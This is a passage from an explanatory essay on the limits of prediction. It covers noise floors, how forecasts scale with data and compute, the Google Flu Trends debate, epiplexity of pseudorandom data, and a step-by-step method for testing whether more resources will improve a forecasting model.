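| Text | Many acceptable ways to continue | Extending fitted curves | Yes, slowly | More context |
| Weather | Chaos, which magnifies small errors in the starting state | Simulations and theories of error growth | Yes, though some training runs stalled | Better observations |
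| Height from DNA | Upbringing and unmeasured variants | Comparing the DNA and heights of relatives or strangers | Little is left for Europeans, much for other groups | Sequencing, parents' heights |
| Life outcomes | Later events and unrecorded facts | A rough simulation for births, nothing comparable for most outcomes | Slightly, in the largest datasets | Questions about people's plans |
| Business time series | Customers' separate choices and shared shocks | Probability theory for sales, fitted curves for other series | Yes, by small amounts | Prices, calendars of events |
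| Stock returns | News, and competition between traders | Disputed statistical limits | Unclear | Information other traders lack |
| World events | Chance and facts nobody knows yet | No good estimate | Probably, up to 2026 | Fresher news, better polls |

### How much is left to learn

Height predictions for Europeans have little excess loss left, so another million European participants would barely improve them, but another million participants of African ancestry could greatly improve predictions for people of that ancestry.

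Progress also lasts longer when more rare patterns remain to be learned. The number of common genetic variants is limited, so once researchers have measured their effects well, little about them is left to learn. Larger collections of text keep adding names, facts and arguments that smaller ones lack.

In *Effective Frontiers*, as in Hutter's model, the data exponent is (a − 1)/a, where a smaller a means a longer tail of rare patterns. Halving the excess takes about 2.8 times as much data when a = 3, but 64 times as much when a = 1.2, because rare patterns then matter much more. A long tail makes progress slow but lets it continue over a wide range of dataset sizes. If pattern frequencies fell exponentially instead, the excess would soon be almost gone.

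### Whether anyone can measure the missing facts

More data can help when the missing information is available to collect before the outcome. For example, asking Dutch adults about their plans for children made births much easier to predict. But no question at age 9 could have revealed that an American boy would spend a school term in his basement six years later.

When nobody can collect the missing facts, changing the question may lower the minimum possible error. Yan and Rahal point out that someone's vote is easier to predict at the next election than at the one two elections later. Asking whether someone will have a child, instead of when, also changes how much of the error comes from chance.

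### How many independent outcomes there are

Forty years of US stock market history contain only 480 monthly returns. Weather records from the same period give a network far more to learn from, because air follows the same physical laws everywhere and the network can use what it learns from Pacific storms to forecast Atlantic ones.

The number of records can overstate how much information a dataset contains, because correlated outcomes partly repeat one another. Suppose the monthly returns of 3,000 shares all have a correlation of 0.2 with one another. Together they provide only about as much information about the average return as five independent shares would. They are more useful for learning why one company does better than another, because a shock that affects both companies equally cancels out of the comparison.

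### Whether the process changes or reacts

Weather records from 1985 are still good training data because the physics has not changed. Stock returns from 1985 are less useful, partly because companies have changed how they pay shareholders. Old data from a changing process can make predictions worse if the model learns patterns that no longer hold.

Some outcomes, unlike a hurricane's path, also respond to the forecast. People who hear that an epidemic is about to surge may stay at home, which makes the forecast wrong. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, list this "prophet dilemma" among the reasons epidemics are hard to predict. Such a forecast may still have been useful because it prompted the precautions. In financial markets, traders who act on a pattern tend to remove it, so using a better model can reduce its future advantage.

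### Whether small gains add up

A retailer makes thousands of stocking decisions a day, so slightly better forecasts can save it a lot of money. A city facing a hurricane makes one decision, whether to evacuate. If it evacuates whenever the chance of a direct hit exceeds 20%, a better forecast changes that decision if it raises the estimate from 18% to 23%, but not if it raises it from 60% to 65%.

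Small gains in accuracy can justify a large investment in some settings and be worthless in others. They matter most when someone uses the forecasts many times and the errors are mostly independent, or when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result.

### The stable-world principle

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *Psychological AI* (2023) that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. He calls this the stable-world principle. Chess is an example, because its rules are fixed and every possible position is known in principle. In situations that can change unexpectedly, he expects simple rules to do as well as complex algorithms, or better.

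He gives the example of a parent choosing whether a child will swim in a river or climb trees. Past records show one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees. But yesterday a neighbour said a crocodile had eaten her child in the river. A parent who just added this to the record would still choose the river, while a sensible parent would suspect that the river had changed.

His main test case is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers chose 45 of 50 million search queries and combined them in a linear formula. The system missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which came outside the usual season. Google enlarged the model to about 160 queries, but the larger model overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015.

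*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos et al., 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that needs no fitting, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits due to flu will equal the latest official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Flu accounted for about 2% of visits on average, so the difference was substantial.

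That comparison used revised official figures. With the figures first published, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. A linear regression on the latest figure alone did slightly better, with an error of 0.24. Using the figure from the same week a year earlier did much worse than any of these, with an error of 0.73 on the revised data.

### Simplicity or adaptability?

The economist Jennifer Castle argues that the rule won because it adapts quickly, and that complex models can adapt too. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, compares it with a model that expects a fixed average level. Suppose weekly figures vary randomly around that level with variance σ², and the level then shifts by d. After the first week, the expected squared errors are:

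- fixed level: σ² + d²
- latest figure: 2σ²

Using the latest figure as the forecast is more accurate when the shift d is larger than σ. When nothing has shifted, it has twice the squared error because it copies last week's noise. It also fails during exponential growth. If cases double every week, it always predicts half the true number.

The test also compared different inputs, because Google Flu Trends used searches but not the latest official figure, which the simple rule copied. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) corrected each estimate with a model that also used flu figures and search estimates from the previous three weeks. The correction cut the squared error by 44% and made the estimates more accurate than the first official figures. Adding the corrected estimates to an ordinary statistical model also improved forecasts one to four weeks ahead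 in all but two regions. In a separate test, *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* found that adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the average error by 16% to 53%, depending on the length of the training period.

Google also hadn't made the best use of the searches. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* reports that in the 2011–12 season, a different model based on searches alone had an average error of 9.8%, compared with 33.1% for Google Flu Trends. The two were about equally accurate in 2009–10. Much of Google's error in 2011–12 was therefore avoidable, and was not caused by noise or a lack of information in the searches.

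Google Flu Trends is also weak evidence about modern AI because it was a linear formula. Ben Taieb and Taylor note that the comparison covered only one disease series and no recent machine-learning methods that learn from many series together. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, tested such methods on about 20 years of flu data from ten US regions. Their simplest comparison was ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates from recent values:

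| Weeks ahead | ARIMA, squared error | Best model, squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.118 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.558 | 0.306 | 45% |
| 3 | 1.163 | 0.475 | 59% |
| 4 | 1.981 | 0.627 | 68% |

The best model combines several pretrained networks. Its advantage over ARIMA is small a week ahead, when the latest figure is still a good guide, and large a month ahead. Gigerenzer reports a similar pattern from an earlier study that used a different baseline, a rule that predicts the latest figure will repeat. None of the study's machine-learning models beat that rule one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network predicted best at three or four weeks.

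Jafari and colleagues also tested ways of adapting a network to change. Retraining it every 10 weeks instead of every 200 lowered its average squared error by about 4%, and pretraining it on flu hospital admissions lowered the error by about 6%. For COVID-19, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that 14 strategies, most of them devised with AI, beat the official US combination of forecasts. That test was retrospective and covered only three weekly forecasting rounds.

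Old data lose value when a process changes, as the stable-world principle holds. The principle is less convincing as an argument for simple methods, because a complex model can use the latest figures as inputs and developers can retrain it. AI systems that forecast world events search for recent news to keep up with such changes. The principle also combines stability with the amount of data, and the two can have separate effects. Gigerenzer cites the Fragile Families study, in which simple methods did as well as complex ones, but its teams had only about 2,000 families to learn from. With data on 4 million Dutch residents, the best model predicted births far better than a simple regression did.

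### Noise that depends on computing power

A sequence can look random to one predictor and be completely predictable to another with the same data. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can reproduce every bit. Someone who knows only the program could try every seed until one matched the bits seen so far. A 40-bit seed has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to check, but a 128-bit seed has about 3 × 10^38, far too many for any existing computer.

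The definition of the noise floor allows unlimited computation, so the floor is almost zero for both seeds once enough bits have appeared. But if the generator has no shortcut, a predictor that cannot complete the search will do no better than guessing, with a log loss of 0.693 nats per bit. Adding compute would make no difference until the search succeeded, when the loss would drop almost to zero. Until then, the curve would look the same as one flattened by a high noise floor, even though nearly all the loss would be above the floor.

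Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define noise and structure relative to an observer with limited computing time. Their definition works as follows:

1. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate similar data, within a time limit T.
2. Add the length of each program in bits to its expected log loss on the whole dataset, also in bits.
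3. Choose the program P* with the smallest total.
4. Call its length the epiplexity, S_T = |P*|, and its expected log loss the time-bounded entropy, H_T.

Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. Both can change when the observer's time limit T changes. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any efficient observer, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A million bits generated from a random 128-bit seed contain only 128 bits of true uncertainty, but an efficient observer sees about a million bits of noise. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

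Nobody can search all possible programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method measures the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss starts at 1 bit per token and falls steadily to 0.5 over a million tokens, the area is 250,000 bits. If the loss never falls, the area is zero, however high the loss. The more rigorous method trains one network on another's output and adds up the differences between the two networks' predictions. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

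In one set of experiments, researchers trained networks on the same data arranged in different orders. Some orders gave a higher training loss, but networks trained on them extracted more structure (higher epiplexity) and did better on unfamiliar tasks. So a higher loss does not always mean that a network has learned less. Order can matter because some calculations are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, since the structure may be irrelevant to it.

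Noise, learnable structure and the cost of learning can all vary separately. In this table, structure is the total excess loss that a predictor pays while learning, a rough equivalent of the area under the loss curve. Each coin has a 70% chance of landing on its favoured side:

| Data | Noise with unlimited computing | Structure within reach | Cost of reducing the excess to 0.001 nats per outcome |
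|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, a million tosses | 611,000 nats | About 6 nats | About 500 tosses |
| 1,000 coins, 1,000 tosses each | 611,000 nats | About 2,800 nats | About 500,000 tosses |
| A million pseudorandom bits, 128-bit seed | 89 nats | Almost none | A search of up to 3 × 10^38 seeds |

The two sets of coins are equally noisy, but there is far more to learn about the second. The pseudorandom bits have almost no true noise, but learning to predict them takes too much compute.

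Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, has no noise. A powerful enough computer could calculate every future grid from the starting one. An observer with less computing power can instead learn to recognise the shapes that emerge and how they move, so it can have more structure worth learning than the short rules suggest.

More compute cannot recover information that is absent from the inputs. It is therefore less likely to help predict a birth three years ahead than to help solve a mathematics problem, where the question determines the answer.

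### How to test a new task

A developer who wants to know whether more resources will help can work through these steps:

1. State the outcome, the inputs and the score, and measure how well a simple baseline does. Yan and Rahal separate errors caused by the model from those caused by badly recorded outcomes and badly measured inputs, so the developer should also check the records.
2. Estimate the noise floor without relying on the model, if possible. When two independent cases have identical inputs, half their average squared difference in outcome estimates the floor on squared error. For events with a 70% chance, two outcomes differ 42% of the time, which gives the correct floor of 0.21.
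3. Plot excess loss against training cases and against compute, with both axes logarithmic. Repeat the plot for the lowest and highest plausible floors.
4. Test more cases, more compute and new inputs separately, then together. Retune the learning rate and other settings each time, and score the predictions on later outcomes if the process may change.

The choice of floor in step 3 can change the apparent trend. Suppose a model has these losses:

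| Training cases | Total loss | Excess, floor 0.20 | Excess, floor 0.21 | Excess, floor 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.310 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 0.226 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

With a floor of 0.21, each tenfold increase in cases removes 60% of the loss above that floor. With a floor of 0.20, progress seems to be slowing, and with a floor of 0.22, it seems to be speeding up. Curves with different floors can fit almost equally well, so a straight line on the logarithmic graph does not prove that the chosen floor is right. Still, if the true floor is between 0.20 and 0.22, further learning from these inputs would lower the loss by between 0.006 and 0.026.

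Separate tests are necessary because one scarce resource can hide the value of another. In *Effective Frontiers*, the scarcest of model size, data and training time determines the excess loss. If data is the limit, a larger model will barely help, and its flat results could look like a noise floor. The tests point to different explanations:

| What lowers the loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
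| More cases with the same inputs | The model had too little data |
| More compute on the same data | The model was too small or had trained too little |
| New inputs, but not more cases or compute | The old inputs had a high floor |
| Only more data and compute together | Each had been limiting the other |
| None of these | The loss is near its floor, or the method has stalled |

If nothing tried so far helps, a different kind of model or a longer search may still show whether the model has stalled or has reached the lowest error that randomness allows. A developer can rarely be certain, because a pseudorandom sequence is deterministic but could pass every test for noise that the developer can feasibly run.
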